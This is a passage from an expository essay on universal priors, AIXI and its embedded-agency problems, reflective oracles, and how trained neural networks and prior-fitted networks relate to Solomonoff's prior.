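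The mathematical obstacle is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its prior, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the prior also excludes worlds containing another AIXI, so the agent can't correctly model an equal. Similarly, AIXItl can't include itself among the programs it tries, because it takes about 2^l times longer than the time limit it sets for them.

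### Repairs

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter analysed a version called joint AIXI, which applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and perceptions. They proved that it can fail even in a simple environment where each perception copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the copying rule, however many times it sees the rule hold.

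The actions in these sequences follow no computable rule. The universal prior therefore has a problem like the one Garrabrant worried about, in which unpredictable bits spoil the forecasts for predictable ones. Rescaling the prior into a proper probability function solves the problem for deterministic environments, but nobody knows whether it does for environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter add that they chose the troublesome actions themselves and that joint AIXI might never choose them.

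A more ambitious repair uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. Given a program and a number p, it answers whether the program prints 1 with probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Allowing the oracle to answer at random in that case prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered "yes" or always answered "no." But if it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 half the time. The probability that the program prints 1 is then exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random.

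Putnam's argument against universal predictors relied on the same trick of doing the opposite of what a predictor forecasts, and ordinary oracles don't escape it. A reflective oracle allows a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses and dominates every member of the class. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proved that this predictor can also learn partial patterns. If every second bit repeats the one before it, the predictor learns this even when the other bits follow no rule, whereas the ordinary universal prior can fail to. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on the predictable bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the others. Because that hypothesis is in the predictor's class, the predictor can't do much worse than it does.

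*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from a model of itself instead of planning them all in advance. This is closer to how people decide, since people making a career decision don't work out every later choice.

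Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, partly because a computer can approach the answers of some reflective oracle in the limit. Its main limitation, which they describe as serious, is that it is still a theory of agents with unlimited computation, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves its own program.

These repairs answer much of the objection that AIXI can't represent a world containing agents like itself, but they don't supply a prior. Kusum's predictor still weights hypotheses by the length of their shortest descriptions, so it depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic construction also works for Bayesian agents in general if the weights can be chosen freely.

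### What trained networks show

General-purpose AI systems can now write software, work on research problems in mathematics and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers built them by training large neural networks, without first settling which prior is correct.

These systems still have a prior. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given any preceding words. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for every possible text, just as multiplication gave the follower of the prime-number rule a coherent prior over colours. The developers chose that prior indirectly, through the network design, training procedure and data, and judged these choices largely by how well the resulting systems performed.

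A network's design can contribute a preference for simplicity even before training. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment by Chris Mingard and colleagues on networks that compute Boolean functions, which give a yes or no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 combinations and therefore 2^128 functions. Somebody who spread their credence evenly over all these functions would be in the same position as the coin-flip reasoner, and could see 127 of a function's answers without learning anything about the last.

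Mingard and colleagues set the networks' parameters at random and recorded the resulting functions. The probability of getting a function f roughly followed 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is a measure of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files, so simpler functions were more likely. Changing how they picked the random parameters made little difference. If the functions people want networks to learn are also simple in this sense, this bias would help explain why networks do well on examples they haven't seen.

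Mingard and colleagues noticed the resemblance to Solomonoff's prior and suggested exploring it further. Sterkenburg doubts that this would explain anything more. Any computable method counts as an approximation of some universal prior, so a resemblance to "the" universal prior can't explain why some networks succeed and others fail. He thinks the finding is interesting because it identifies one particular preference, and that the next step is to ask which kinds of data that preference suits.

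Other researchers have deliberately tried to teach networks a prior. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs with limited running time, so that the networks' predictions would approximate those of the universal prior. A *prior-fitted network* applies the same idea to whatever prior its designer chooses. The designer writes a program that generates artificial data sets from the prior, then trains the network to predict a missing part of each data set from the rest.

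In the urn example, suppose we generate a million sequences of ten colours and train a network to predict the tenth colour from the first nine, minimising log loss. After nine whites, its best estimate of the probability that the tenth is white is the proportion of training sequences starting with nine whites that also have a white tenth.

| How we generate the sequences | Begin with nine whites | Of these, tenth is white | Best forecast |
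|---|---|---|---|
| Random chance of white for each urn | about 100,000 | about 90,900 | 10/11 |
| A fair coin for each ball | about 1,950 | about 980 | 1/2 |
| Ten white and ten black balls, not replaced | about 60 | about 5 | 1/11 |

With enough training, the same network could therefore imitate any of the three reasoners. It never has to apply Bayes' theorem explicitly, because training has taught it to approximate the posterior. TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables of data, learned from artificial tables that its designers generated largely from random causal models. For such problems, the calculation that Bayesians used to find hardest is now automatic, and much of the designer's remaining work is choosing the generator, which determines the prior.

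The success of trained systems is evidence that engineers can build capable machines without first solving the problem of the priors. It is weak evidence about whether a uniquely correct prior exists. People also reasoned well for thousands of years without knowing of one, and someone who believes in a correct prior can say that good systems come close enough to it.

Hutter himself considered one reason his definition might not lead to a practical system. Evolution may have stored the results of an enormous amount of computation in our genes, and human reasoning may depend on those results. If so, he wrote, AIXI would still lack the important part, and nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition. Networks trained on human writing can learn some of this information indirectly, which may be partly why they got further than attempts to approximate AIXI.

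### What the theory is for

Many researchers who study idealized agents never expected to build one. Bensinger thought Solomonoff induction was inadequate even as an ideal, but still considered it useful. He described progress as moving from informal philosophy to exact mathematics and then to engineering, and put Solomonoff induction in the middle stage. It can serve as an ideal to compare actual reasoning against and help explain why some habits work. For example, it provides a precise sense in which "Thor did it" is a more complicated explanation of lightning than a long account of the weather, even though it sounds simpler. On this view, a theory succeeds if it makes reasoning easier to understand, even if engineers never use it.

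Sterkenburg finds little practical guidance in this particular ideal. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible in the prior, and he questions whether so much math was needed to reach that advice.

He seems right about prediction, where the most useful questions concern particular data and methods. The theory has been more useful for studying agents, though mainly by exposing mistakes. Leike and Hutter's proof refuted the hope that an agent with a universal prior and unlimited computing power would eventually correct any bad assumption it started with. The reason also applies to a small Bayesian agent with two buttons. If it is sure enough that one of them leads to disaster, it will never press that button to find out.
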